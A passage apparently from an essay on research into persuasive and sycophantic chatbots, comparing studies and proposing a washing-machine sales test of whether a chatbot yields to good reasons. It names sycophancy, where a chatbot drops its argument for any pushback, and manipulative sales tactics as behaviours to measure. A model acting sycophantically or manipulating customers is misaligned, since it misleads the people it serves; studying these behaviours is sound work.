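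| Yue and colleagues | Resistance, in a simulated user | Strength of manipulative tactics |

Jiang and colleagues came closest to measuring reciprocity, because they recorded changes on both sides. But they didn't check whether the chatbot responded to the quality of people's arguments, and it had no aim beyond defending its position. Ma, Shapira and their colleagues varied the quality of the support, but their models were answering quiz questions, not trying to influence anyone.

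Combining the two approaches would give a better test. Suppose researchers told a shopping chatbot to sell the €900 washing machine by emphasizing its protection against leaks. Some customers would reply that they live on the ground floor and keep the machine in a tiled room with a drain, so a leak would do no harm. Others would keep repeating that they don't want to spend that much. A chatbot open to reasons would drop the argument about leaks much more often for the customers with the drain. A sycophantic chatbot would drop it for both groups, and a closed one would drop it for neither.

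The researchers would then have to see what the chatbot did next. If it agreed that leaks weren't a problem and recommended the cheaper machine, the customer's reply would have changed its aim, at least in that conversation. If it agreed but began praising the longer guarantee, she would have changed only its sales pitch. The shop might well consider a chatbot that recommended the cheaper machine faulty, since it had ignored its instructions.
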